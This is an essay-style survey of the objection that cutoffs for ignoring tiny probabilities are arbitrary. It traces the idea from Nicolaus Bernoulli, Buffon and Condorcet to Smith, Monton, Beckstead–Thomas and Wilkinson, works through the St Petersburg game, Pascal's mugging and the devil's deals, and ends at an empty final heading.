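# The threshold-arbitrariness objection to discounting tiny probabilities

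## The first cutoffs for negligible chances, from Nicolaus Bernoulli to Condorcet

The threshold-arbitrariness objection is an argument in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It is aimed at probability discounting, the view that a decision-maker should, or at least may, treat a possibility as having no chance once its probability falls below some cutoff. Critics answer that nobody can say where the cutoff lies, and that any particular number seems arbitrary even though it can determine what a person ought to do. The worry is almost as old as the view. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician from Basel, proposed ignoring very small chances in 1714, but by 1728 he was admitting that he could not say how small a chance must be to be ignored.

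Probability discounting departs from the standard rule, which is to maximize expected utility. A prospect is any gamble or option, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Give each outcome $o$ a utility $u(o)$, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of a prospect $X$ is then the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability:

$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

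Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, discusses two arguments for ranking prospects by expected utility. One derives the rule from axioms about rational preference. The other is that in the long run, the average gain per gamble will very probably be close to the expected utility. Kosonen points out that the long-run argument gives no support when the good outcome is so unlikely that even a lifetime of tries will almost certainly fail to produce it. Those are the cases in which people start wanting to ignore small probabilities.

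### Two offers that make ignoring small chances attractive

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2^n$ dollars if the first head comes on flip $n$. The player has a half chance of 2 dollars, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite. Someone who values money at face value should therefore pay any finite price to play, but hardly anybody would. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even 25 dollars, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) reports that this estimate is widely shared. The chance of winning more than 25 dollars is one in sixteen.

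The textbook answer is that extra money matters less the more one has. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published it in 1738, measuring utility by the logarithm of money, which makes the game worth about 4 dollars. But the puzzle returns if the prizes grow faster. If a first head on flip $n$ pays $10^{2^n}$ dollars, the expected utility is infinite even on the logarithmic measure. So one has to cap utility or discount the tiny probabilities of long runs of tails.

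Pascal's mugging raises the same difficulty without infinite sums. In Kosonen's retelling of Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a little money. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give his story any positive probability and your utilities have no upper limit, he can keep raising the promised reward until paying has the higher expected utility. Accepting this result leads towards fanaticism, the view that any sure finite good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good.

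Most people would rather dismiss the mugger's story as too unlikely to bother with. The simplest rule for doing this, known as naive discounting, requires a numerical cutoff. It ignores every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and maximizes expected utility over the outcomes that are left. Under this rule, the St Petersburg game is worth a modest finite sum, and we would refuse the mugger.

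### Nicolaus Bernoulli looks for the point where a chance becomes nothing

The original puzzle, which used a die, was one of several problems that Nicolaus sent to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. A player would receive 1 coin if the first six came on the first throw, 2 coins if it came on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Montmort thought the problem was easy. Nicolaus showed him what he had missed in a reply dated 20 February 1714, translated in Richard Pulskamp's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

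Let $x$ be the value of the game. One time in six the player gets his coin at once. Otherwise he faces the same game again with every prize doubled, which is worth $2x$. So $x = (1 + 5\cdot 2x)/6$, which gives $x = -1/4$, and that makes no sense as a price. Adding up the infinite series gives an infinite price, and a player who paid that would be sure to lose. Nicolaus concluded that the fair value of a gamble is not always the probability-weighted average of its prizes. He held that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. He extended the point to lotteries with one or two large prizes, where he thought a ticket was worth less than its proportional share of the prize money.

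In the same letter he calls it "morally impossible" that no six should come up in a finite number of throws. The term came from his uncle Jakob Bernoulli, who called a thing morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that no one can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is only as large as that difference. Neugebauer (2010) recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that Jakob wanted magistrates to fix the standard for moral certainty, say at 99/100 or 999/1,000 of certainty, so that judges could not favour one side. On that view the number is a convention. This is enough for a court, which mainly needs everyone to use the same standard, but a gambler can't use a convention to work out what a ticket is worth.

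Nicolaus wanted to know what a ticket is worth, but in 1728 he could not find a way to work it out. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had replaced the die with a coin, kept the prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins, and suggested that beyond some vast fortune more money adds nothing. With a ceiling of $2^{24}$ coins, the game was worth 13. Nicolaus replied that sensible people refuse to pay 20 coins because they treat the loss as certain, not because extra money stops adding value. Pricing the game would therefore require deciding how small a probability must be to count as null, which he wrote "is impossible to determine". There is no more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as null than a chance of 1/99.

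Nicolaus tried to infer the cutoff from people's behaviour. Suppose a sensible man won't pay 20 coins to play because he thinks it impossible to win that much. The prizes of 32 coins and up have a combined chance of 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so he treats a chance of 1/32 as zero. But the 16-coin prize also has a chance of 1/32. If he ignores that prize too, the game is worth 2 coins. If he ignores only the prizes above 20 coins, the game is worth 2½, the figure Nicolaus gave his cousin Daniel in 1732. Nicolaus did not know which reasoning was better. The choice depends on whether one adds up the chances of the big prizes before comparing them with the cutoff or compares each chance separately, and the idea of a negligible chance gives no reason to prefer either method.

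Cramer thought the difficulty counted in favour of his own solution. He could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, he answered, but he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero. (His ceiling was hardly less of a choice. He picked $2^{24}$ because it made the sum easy.)

### Buffon's man of fifty-six

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon believed he could determine the cutoff. He published his argument in 1777, in a work translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He wanted a unit for measuring hopes and fears, and chose the fear of death because it affects people more than any other. So he looked for a chance of death that leaves a reasonable person unmoved.

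Buffon's mortality tables give odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will live more than another day. Such a man has mature judgment and plenty of experience, and he does not fear dying within a day. Buffon concludes that any chance as small as this chance of dying, or smaller, "must be regarded as zero". He applies the result to hopes as well, since he thinks they differ from fears only as positive differs from negative. He applies it with even more confidence to all lesser matters, because a chance too small to make a man fear for his life is surely too small to excite him about money. He then rounds the figure to 1/10,000.

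Buffon illustrates the point with a lottery that has one prize and ten thousand blanks. A man who buys a single ticket, he says, has zero hope. If the man insists on hoping and buys a ticket every day, one could cure him by betting him at even odds that he will die before he wins. But this bet works against the principle. The even odds are fair only because the daily chances of winning and of dying are about the same size, and one can't compare their sizes after setting both to zero.

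Buffon also raises an objection to his own view. If a friend entrusts us with a large sum, we write a note about it the same day in case we die, so we do act as if sudden death had some probability. He replies that we write the note out of honesty, to give the friend peace of mind, and not because we fear dying in the next 24 hours. But the note can only reassure a friend who thinks the chance of our dying that soon is worth guarding against, and if Buffon is right, a wise friend would not think so.

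He considers another difficulty: hope seems to need less probability than fear does, so perhaps neither feeling measures anything exactly. He replies that he is measuring the reasons for the feelings, not the feelings themselves. That is a sensible aim, but his number came from an absence of fear. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, the historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people are calm about such risks, but held that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if a public lottery were to choose a victim for immediate death and our name stood on one of its ten thousand tickets. If not, the calm of the man of 56 shows only that he isn't thinking about his chances.

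Daniel Bernoulli had seen the argument before it was printed, and Buffon quotes his letter of 19 March 1762 in a note. Daniel liked the method but not the result. The mortality tables include people who are already ill, who are certainly not free of fear. Someone who is calm because he is well has a much smaller chance of dying that day than the tables give him, so the principle "seems rather to lead to" 1/100,000. Buffon conceded that a healthy man's odds might be a little better than ten thousand to one, but saw hardly any need to go as far as a hundred thousand. He added that the difference, although very large, did not change his main conclusions.

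### Condorcet's fraction

The third well-known number comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. According to Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, Condorcet calculated that the probability of avoiding a false conviction in a just society must be at least 144,767/144,768, or about 0.999993, so the highest risk he would tolerate was 1/144,768. By the usual account, he too based his number on mortality, but where Buffon had used a single risk of death, Condorcet used the slight difference between the risks at two ages, which people do not worry about.

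Condorcet's purpose differed somewhat from Buffon's, and Neugebauer notes that he objected to treating small probabilities as equal to zero. A court that accepts a risk of 1/144,768 can still regret it and keep trying to reduce it, whereas Buffon wanted his man to give the matter no thought. Later writers still put the two fractions side by side. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* mentions both as attempts to put a number on moral certainty, calls the number obviously arbitrary and drops the subject, allowing only that each man might work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard.

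### Does the choice of number matter?

Buffon's answer to Daniel Bernoulli can be checked by running naive discounting with each of the three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Coin game, prizes of $2^n$ dollars | Nicolaus's die game of 1713 | Stranger with a 1 in 50,000 chance of honesty | Stranger with a 1 in 120,000 chance of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 (Buffon) | 13 dollars | 312 million coins | refuse | refuse |
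| 1/100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 16 dollars | 239 billion coins | pay | refuse |
| 1/144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 dollars | 663 billion coins | pay | pay |

He was right about the coin game. A first head on flip 13 has a chance of 1/8,192, which is above Buffon's cutoff, and a first head on flip 14 has a chance of 1/16,384, which is below it. That leaves thirteen outcomes, each adding a dollar to the game's expected value, and rescaling their probabilities adds less than a cent. Making the cutoff ten times stricter includes three more outcomes, which add three dollars. The effect is similar for Buffon's rule about unexplained regularities in nature, which doubles the odds of a repetition with every observation. His cutoff makes a repetition morally certain after fourteen observations, and Daniel's would have required seventeen.

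The coin game is an easy test for a cutoff, though, because the prize doubles each time the chance halves, so every outcome adds the same amount to the price. With the die, each further throw doubles the prize while the chance falls by only a sixth. Every outcome therefore adds five-thirds as much as the one before, and the last few outcomes above the cutoff supply nearly all the value. Here Daniel's correction multiplies the price by more than 700, and even Buffon's own cutoff gives a price that nobody of good sense would pay. To reach a sensible price in this game, Buffon would have to rely mostly on his second principle, that money beyond a person's needs is worth little or nothing.

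In the mugging, all the value comes from a single outcome. Suppose you give the stranger a 1 in 50,000 chance of keeping his promise. Under Buffon's cutoff, you ignore the promise and keep your money. Under Daniel's, the thousand quadrillion happy days he promises have an expected value of 20 trillion happy days, so you should pay almost anything he asks.

A magician from the Seventh Dimension is unlikely to be given odds that good, and at more realistic odds all three eighteenth-century cutoffs imply refusing his offer. Neugebauer lists later cutoffs from the mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1939 called events impossible on the human scale below a probability of $10^{-6}$ and impossible on the terrestrial scale below $10^{-15}$. If the magician has a $10^{-12}$ chance of delivering, his offer is worth nothing under the human-scale cutoff and a million happy days in expectation under the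 terrestrial one.

Buffon argued that if a chance is too small to matter when a man's life is at stake, it is too small to matter when anything less is at stake. This argument doesn't apply to Pascal's mugger, who offers much more than one life. A 56-year-old's calm about the chance of his own death doesn't show that an equally small chance can be ignored when the stakes are larger.

### Three complaints in one

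People who call the cutoff arbitrary can mean different things, and an answer to one of the complaints may leave the others standing.

Sometimes they mean that the number has no principle behind it. Buffon did offer a principle, which was to ignore the chances that reasonable people ignore. But the cutoff this gives depends on whose behaviour one examines. In Neugebauer's experiments with shortened St Petersburg games, participants offered no more for versions that allowed more than six tails in a row. He infers that they neglected chances of 1/64 and below, a cutoff more than 150 times Buffon's. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, granted that there is usually no good theoretical reason to prefer $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$. He didn't think this a serious fault, since he saw little need to worry about small differences between small probabilities. His reply is reasonable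 for the coin game but much less so for the mugging. More recently, Bradley Monton has answered the objection by letting the cutoff differ from person to person.

A separate objection applies to any sharp cutoff, even one whose location is perfectly justified. Nicolaus raised it with his remark about 1/99 and 1/100. With a cutoff at 1/10,000, Buffon's man has no reason to think about dying today when his daily risk of death is 1 in 10,190, but he has one when he is a little older and the risk is 1 in 9,999, though little else has changed. Similarly, a 1 in 9,999 chance of a billion dollars is worth about 100,000 dollars, while a 1 in 10,001 chance is worth nothing.

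The remaining objection is that one can't apply a cutoff before deciding which event the probability describes. Daniel Bernoulli's letter relied on this point, since a healthy man of 56 has a different chance of dying today than men of 56 in general. Nicolaus faced the same problem when he could not decide whether to count the large prizes together or separately. Buffon could likewise have chosen a period other than a day. At his odds, a man of 56 has about 1 chance in 28 of dying within the year, which is far above the cutoff, although the chance for each day taken separately falls below it. The later literature calls this the problem of individuation, which is how to decide which possibilities to count as one outcome and which as several.

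## 2014 to 2019: Smith and Monton defend a cutoff that varies between people and situations

Buffon wanted a single cutoff for everyone, but two philosophers who revived probability discounting in the 2010s let it vary. Nicholas J. J. Smith lets it vary between situations, and Bradley Monton lets it vary between people. If no single number is correct, the failure to find one doesn't count against discounting. But both philosophers then need to explain why a particular person may ignore a particular chance, and what happens when someone faces the same small chance repeatedly.

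### Smith's argument from practical precision

Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, set out to solve a puzzle that Harris Nover and Alan Hájek had published ten years earlier. Their Pasadena game has the same coin flips as the St Petersburg game, but wins alternate with losses. A first head on flip 1 wins 2 dollars, on flip 2 it costs 2 dollars, on flip 3 it wins 8/3 dollars, on flip 4 it costs 4 dollars, and in general the payoff is $(-1)^{n-1}2^n/n$. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

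$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

In this order the terms add up to about 69 cents. But the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so reordering the terms can produce any total. Nothing in the game makes one order the right one. The game therefore has no expected utility, and the standard rule can't determine what it is worth.

Smith's method, which he calls Truncation, leaves out outcomes whose probability is below a cutoff. Only finitely many remain, and a finite sum is the same in any order. With Buffon's cutoff of 1/10,000, the game is worth 73 cents. With a cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it is worth 68 cents. The second cutoff is 200 billion times smaller, but using it instead of the first changes the game's value by about five cents.

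Decision theory already tells us to ignore outcomes with zero probability. As Kosonen reports the argument, Smith adds that deciding is a practical activity, and that practical activities cannot require infinite precision. A carpenter who has to cut a plank two metres long has done the job if the plank is within a millimetre of that length. Likewise, a person who ignores outcomes with probabilities close enough to zero has done what the theory asks. How close is close enough depends on the task, so Smith proposes no universal cutoff. He also claims only that people may ignore such outcomes, so a person who takes every outcome into account makes no mistake.

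This is a fair reply to the complaint that the number has no principle behind it, since nobody asks a carpenter to justify a tolerance of one millimetre rather than 1.1. But the carpenter works to a millimetre because an error of that size won't spoil the shelf, though it would ruin a lens. Similarly, an error of one in a trillion in a probability is harmless when 100 dollars is at stake, but when the prize is a thousand quadrillion happy days, it amounts to a million days in expectation. If tolerances shrink as the stakes grow, the mugger can always promise enough to make his offer count. Smith could correctly object that this measures the damage by expected utility, which is the rule in dispute, but he would then need another account of when an error is harmless, and he can't get one from the carpenter example.

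Hájek criticised Smith's proposal in the same issue of *Mind*, discussing among other things the role of idealization in decision theory. The theory usually describes an ideally rational agent, who can calculate without effort. People have good practical reasons to round off, but it is less clear why such an agent would. Smith also accepts that, with Truncation, the value of a gamble to an ideally rational agent depends on the tolerance as well as on the values and probabilities of its outcomes. Two people who agree about every payoff and probability in the Pasadena game can therefore price it differently, one at 73 cents and the other at 68.

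A restriction that Kosonen mentions in a footnote matters more to the dispute about tiny chances of vast rewards. Smith holds that the cutoff might not apply to prospects with only finitely many possible outcomes. The mugging in its usual form has only two outcomes, since the stranger either delivers or doesn't. So Smith's argument suits the infinite games he designed it for but may not apply to the mugging. Even if it does, it would make refusing the stranger permissible without making it irrational to pay him.

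*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance to derive a permission that varies with the situation, without anyone having to judge what is close enough or pick a cutoff. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. The paper adds the same background uncertainty to every option, to represent whatever the agent's choice doesn't affect, and then forbids only the options that some alternative dominates. In one worked case, the background has a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 units of zero. The rule then constrains choices about moderate chances of modest payoffs nearly as tightly as expected utility does, but leaves much more freedom in choices about very small chances of very large payoffs. How much more depends on the spread of the background and the size of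 the more certain payoffs they are weighed against, so nobody can name in advance a probability that is always safe to ignore.

### Monton's one life and fifty tails

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) makes the stronger claim that we ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximize expected utility will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". He reasons that you only live once, and that maximizing expected utility gives too little weight to how your one life actually goes.

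Suppose a woman pays every day for eighty years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something wonderful. She makes about 29,000 payments, and the chance that even one of them wins her anything is about 1 in 34 million. Her possible lives are excellent on average, but she will almost certainly lead one of the poor ones, in which she never wins.

This is a good reason to distrust tiny chances, but it doesn't support any particular cutoff. If anything, it supports a much higher one than Monton's, because an event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day also has a 97 percent chance of never happening in eighty years.

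Monton holds that the cutoff is subjective within reason. According to Kosonen, he would call a cutoff of 1/2 irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but he lets each person choose a cutoff between these. His own is roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, which he explains by saying that he treats a run of at least fifty tails as having zero probability.

The two figures don't quite match, because the chance of fifty tails in a row is $1/2^{50}$, or about 1 in 1.13 quadrillion, which is above his cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion. They do match if he applies the cutoff to each outcome of the St Petersburg game separately. He would then count a first head on flip 50, which has a chance of 1 in 1.13 quadrillion, but ignore a first head on flip 51, which has a chance of 1 in 2.25 quadrillion, or on any later flip. This means ignoring every outcome that could follow fifty tails, although their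 combined chance is above the cutoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli met the same difficulty at 1/32.

On this reading fifty outcomes remain, each adding a dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth 50 dollars. That is twice the 25 dollars that Hacking thought few people would pay. The result is far worse for the die game of 1713, which would be worth about $1.7 \times 10^{40}$ coins. And if Monton gave the mugger a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest, he would have to count the whole promised payoff. He can refuse only if he thinks honesty is more than a thousand times less likely than that.

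### Is a personal cutoff like a taste for risk?

One person will pay 40 dollars for a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars, and another will pay only 30. Decision theorists don't usually ask either of them to justify the figure. If a cutoff is personal in the same way, then Selten's remark that theory rarely favours $10^{-5}$ over $10^{-10}$ is no objection to it, because theory doesn't tell people how willing to gamble they should be either. Hey and colleagues add that Selten accepted treating very small probabilities as zero, at least as a description of how people behave, and was not at all surprised when experimental subjects seemed to do it.

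In practice, one can infer a person's taste for risk from the prices he is willing to pay, but he may have no cutoff to infer. Few people have any feeling about whether to start ignoring a chance after fifty tails or after fifty-one. The cutoff of 1/64 that Neugebauer inferred from his experiments is about 30 trillion times Monton's, and a person who applied it would never insure a house against fire. A cutoff based on people's choices is therefore far too high, and letting each person settle on a number after reflection leaves open what they would be reflecting on.

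Differences in cutoff can also have much larger effects than ordinary differences in taste. The cautious gambler and the bold one are 10 dollars apart, while Buffon and Monton could agree about everything else and still differ by a million happy days over the mugger's promise. The phrase "within reason" also brings back some of the arbitrariness objection. If 1/2 is too high for a reasonable person and 1/10,000 is not, then the highest reasonable cutoff is somewhere in between, and Nicolaus could ask why it is 1/100 and not 1/99. Monton could reply that such limits are vague.

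Kosonen allows that a subjective cutoff may be reasonable for a person's own preferences, but finds it less plausible in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. Suppose two members of a health board are considering a vaccine that kills 1 patient in 100,000. One has a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and ignores the risk of death. The other has a cutoff of 1 in a million and thinks the benefits must outweigh that risk. They disagree about what is good for the patients, and neither can settle that by reporting a personal taste. The board could adopt a standard by convention, as Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to do, but that wouldn't make the vaccine any better or worse for the patients.

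So the personal cutoff works best for someone who gambles with his own money and bears the results alone, though even he faces a problem if he gambles more than once.

### Small risks that come back every day

Suppose Buffon's man of 56 can buy a pill each morning, for one coin, that removes that day's risk of dying. The risk is 1 in 10,190, just below the cutoff of 1/10,000, so he treats it as zero and doesn't buy the pill. He reasons the same way every morning. If the daily risk stayed constant (it would really rise with age), he would have a 30 percent chance of dying within ten years. But if someone had offered him a ten-year supply at the start for 3,650 coins, he would have counted the full 30 percent and might well have thought it a bargain.

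Yoaav Isaacs raised the problem of repeated choices in his 2016 paper *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*. Smith, in a reply published the same year, and later Monton answered that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. On this view, the man should decide once whether to take the pill every day, and he should take it because the total risk of skipping it is far above the cutoff.

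The reply gives the right advice about the pill, but it undermines Buffon's conclusion. Counting two days together raises the risk of death to 1 in 5,095, which is above the cutoff. Nearly every day of a man's life is next to a similar day, so he can hardly ever treat the chance of dying today as zero.

The problem is less pressing if the cutoff is much lower. Someone who ignored a hundred separate risks of 1 in 2 quadrillion every day for eighty years would run a total risk of only about 1 in 700 million. Repeated choices are therefore a reason to set the cutoff low, while the mugging is a reason to set it high. Together, these reasons narrow the range of sensible cutoffs for a given person, but the range is still far too wide to determine a single number.

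Kosonen asks what such a person should do at the last choice in a series. On the final morning, the man's remaining risk is the same 1 in 10,190 that he would ignore if it came up only once. He could be resolute and carry out his original plan unless something unexpected has happened. He would then take the last pill because of mornings that are already over. Kosonen argues that combining this policy with probability discounting leads to untenable results in other cases.

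### Which choices belong together?

Evaluating similar choices together requires a way to tell which choices are similar enough. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post that defends discounting, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. One mile then carries a risk of 1 in 500 million. A driver who ignores risks below 1 in 100 million will never wear a seatbelt if she decides mile by mile, but she will if she decides once for a 500-mile trip. The post recommends adding up the risk and adopting a policy for the total.

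It isn't obvious whether she should add up the risk from this trip, this year's driving, all the driving she will ever do, or every small risk she takes with her body. The choice hardly matters for seatbelts, because at 10,000 miles a year her risk is 1 in 50,000 per year and about 1 in 1,000 over fifty years, both far above her cutoff.

How someone groups the offers matters a great deal with muggers. Suppose she has Monton's cutoff and gives each stranger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest. A single offer is below the cutoff, so she can ignore it. If she expects six independent offers in her lifetime and counts them together, the chance that at least one is honest is above the cutoff, and she ought to pay all six. If one of the six strangers comes from the Eighth Dimension and she counts only the offers that mention the Seventh, the chance is at the cutoff, and the verdict depends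 on how she rounds. An expected utility maximizer avoids this problem because she gets the same answer however she groups the offers.

The forum post criticizes Monton for declining to describe how collective evaluation works, and points out that both extremes fail. If we combine all possibilities before applying the cutoff, we never ignore any of them, because one of them is certain to happen. If we apply the cutoff before combining any, a driver ignores the small risk of a crash on each trip and never wears a seat belt.

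A comment under the post suggests a less arbitrary line, counting future choices only to the extent that the present decision influences them. If a driver talks herself out of wearing a seatbelt today, the same reasoning will probably persuade her tomorrow, so accepting it is much riskier than today's trip alone. She needs no special rule about groups, because she can apply her cutoff to all the effects of what she is doing now. This also means that a driver who could skip the belt once without forming a habit may do so, which seems acceptable.

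The line leaves out most of what other people do, since she has little influence over them. Kosonen describes a case where this would be disastrous. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Say there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, and every operator uses Buffon's cutoff. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. But each operator treats her own chance of success as zero, so if firing has any downside, nobody fires.

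To avoid this, the operators would have to consider what they can achieve together. An operator should then fire if there are many other systems, but not if hers is the only one. Kosonen objects that her duty now depends on the choices other people face, even when they are far away and she can't influence them. It is also strange that she has a duty to fire when her shot is added to 99,999 others and will almost certainly make no difference, but not when her system is the Earth's only hope.

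Discounting is also harder to defend for larger groups. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse of us would want the option with the highest expected value chosen every time if we considered the larger series each decision belongs to. Within a single life, this argument does little to challenge someone who refuses one-in-a-trillion offers, because a lifetime of them will almost certainly yield nothing. But if eight billion people each accepted a thousand such independent offers, about eight of the offers would yield something. Whether to pay the mugger would then depend on whether the relevant series is one person's choices or everybody's.

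## 2020 to 2024: gambles that barely differ fall on opposite sides of the cutoff

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of gambles in which each new offer replaces the last. Any cutoff has to separate two offers that are almost the same. Evaluating similar choices together doesn't help here, because the person only ever holds one gamble.

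### The devil's deals

You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$. Deal $n$ gives $10^n$ years with probability $0.999^n$, and if your ticket fails, you die that night. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each looks like a good trade. But after 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

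Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking prospects has one of three unwelcome features: it is timid, fanatical (they say "reckless") or non-transitive. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however small a drop must be to count as slight. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

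To see why, suppose a theory isn't timid, and say that a drop of 0.1 percent counts as slight. Then some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is better than a sure payoff $x$, some still larger payoff with probability $0.999^2$ is better than that, and so on. The probability falls below any positive $p$ after about $1000 \ln(1/p)$ steps. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than getting $x$ for sure. This reasoning works for every $x$ and every $p$, so the theory is fanatical.

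Beckstead and Thomas assume that any probability has a range on both sides that counts as close to it. Without this assumption, the steps that count as slight could get smaller and smaller, so that the probability approaches some limit and never falls below it. Because of that range, once the chain is near the limit, one step reaches it and the next goes past it.

They don't pursue non-transitivity. Someone with non-transitive preferences could consider every swap an improvement and still pay to exchange the last ticket for the first, and the devil could then start again. People who reject both non-transitivity and fanaticism must therefore refuse at least one swap.

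### Where the cutoffs fall

Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 falls between deals 9,205 and 9,206, whose chances are 1 in 9,993 and 1 in 10,003. Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion falls between deals 35,214 and 35,215. Someone who uses Buffon's cutoff refuses deal 9,206, which offers ten times as many years of life as deal 9,205, because its chance is a thousandth smaller. They would refuse it however many years it offered. They would also prefer one extra second of life at deal 9,205's chance to all the years of deal 9,206.

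He also accepts every swap before that one, so the cutoff stops the devil far too late to help him much. Under naive discounting, deal 9,205 is worth about $10^{9{,}201}$ years, so he prefers it to a sure year, even though it gives him a 99.99 percent chance of dying that night.

To keep at least a 90 percent chance of living, you would have to stop after 105 deals, which would require raising the cutoff to 9/10. You would then also ignore an 80 percent chance of dying in an operation. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold seems to exclude all and only the objectionable long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, any sure payoff is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one, which is hardly less objectionable. I think this is because whether a gamble is objectionable depends partly on what you give up for it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a long life is worth the effort of fastening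 a seatbelt but not worth giving up a guaranteed year of life, and a cutoff based on probability alone treats both choices the same way.

The cutoff causes more trouble when the outcomes are bad. Someone who ignores probabilities below it would rather risk $10^{80}$ years of misery at a probability just under the cutoff than one year of misery at a probability just over it. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as untenable.

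They also give an argument against timidity that doesn't rely on the intuition that each swap is good. Adapted to Buffon's cutoff, it starts with a machine that has a 1 in 9,950 chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. A new model is equally likely to switch on, and then saves 10,000 lives, or 999 in the one case in a hundred where it malfunctions. When it switches on, it almost certainly saves ten times as many lives as the old model, and at worst it saves one fewer. But its chance of saving 10,000 is 1 in 10,051, so someone using Buffon's cutoff ignores that chance and prefers the old model.

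### Wilkinson's dilemma

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) uses a similar series to argue for fanaticism. Saving one stranger for certain seems worse than saving ten billion with probability 0.999999, which seems worse than saving some far larger number with probability $0.999999^2$. About 9.2 million such steps bring the probability below 1/10,000. The argument relies on transitivity and a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs. According to this principle, there is some fixed fraction $r$ below 1 such that, for any gamble, a large enough increase in the payoff outweighs multiplying the chance of success by $r$.

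Wilkinson grants that people may find it easier to reject this principle than to accept fanaticism. He allows that there may be a probability, perhaps an unknown or vague one, below which no payoff can compensate, and that accepting this may be "a small price to pay". He then adds a dilemma to show that rejecting the principle has worse implications than it first seems.

If fanaticism is false, there is some sure value $v$ and some tiny probability $\varepsilon$ such that no payoff with probability $\varepsilon$ is better than $v$. Some payoff $V$ with probability $\varepsilon$ may still be better than a smaller sure value $v'$. If so, multiplying both payoffs by $k = v/v'$ raises the sure value to $v$, and the gamble is no longer better. The ranking has changed even though the probabilities and the ratio between the payoffs are the same, which violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence.

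If utility is bounded, multiplying every outcome by the same number can reverse a person's preference. Suppose her utility for $x$ happy years is $x/(x+100)$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. She prefers a 90 percent chance of two years to one year for sure, since $0.9 \times 2/102$ is greater than $1/101$. But she prefers 10,000 years for sure to a 90 percent chance of 20,000. This would be sensible for money, but Wilkinson assumes that every additional happy life adds the same value, and on that assumption it is hard to see why larger numbers should reverse the ranking.

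The alternative is that no payoff with probability $\varepsilon$, however large, is better than any positive sure value, however small. In that case, however finely we divide the range from $\varepsilon$ to 1, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any positive payoff at the higher one. Otherwise we could construct another chain leading to fanaticism. Wilkinson notes that naive discounting has this result. It satisfies Scale Independence, because multiplying the payoffs doesn't change which outcomes are below the cutoff, but it is absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability near the cutoff.

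This sensitivity would matter in practice, because people can't estimate probabilities precisely. If Buffon's man thinks the chance of a vast reward is somewhere between 1 in 9,990 and 1 in 10,010, he can't tell whether the offer is worth nearly everything he has or nothing. For an expected utility maximizer, the offer's value would differ by only 0.2 percent between those two probabilities.

A discounter can reply that fanatics are just as sensitive to small differences near zero, since they hold that raising the chance of a large enough good from zero to one in $10^{100}$ can outweigh any sure good. Wilkinson answers that going from impossible to possible is a change of kind, while crossing a cutoff is only a change of degree. That seems right, but nobody can tell whether the chance that the mugger is honest is zero or one in $10^{100}$ either.

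### A vague cutoff, or several

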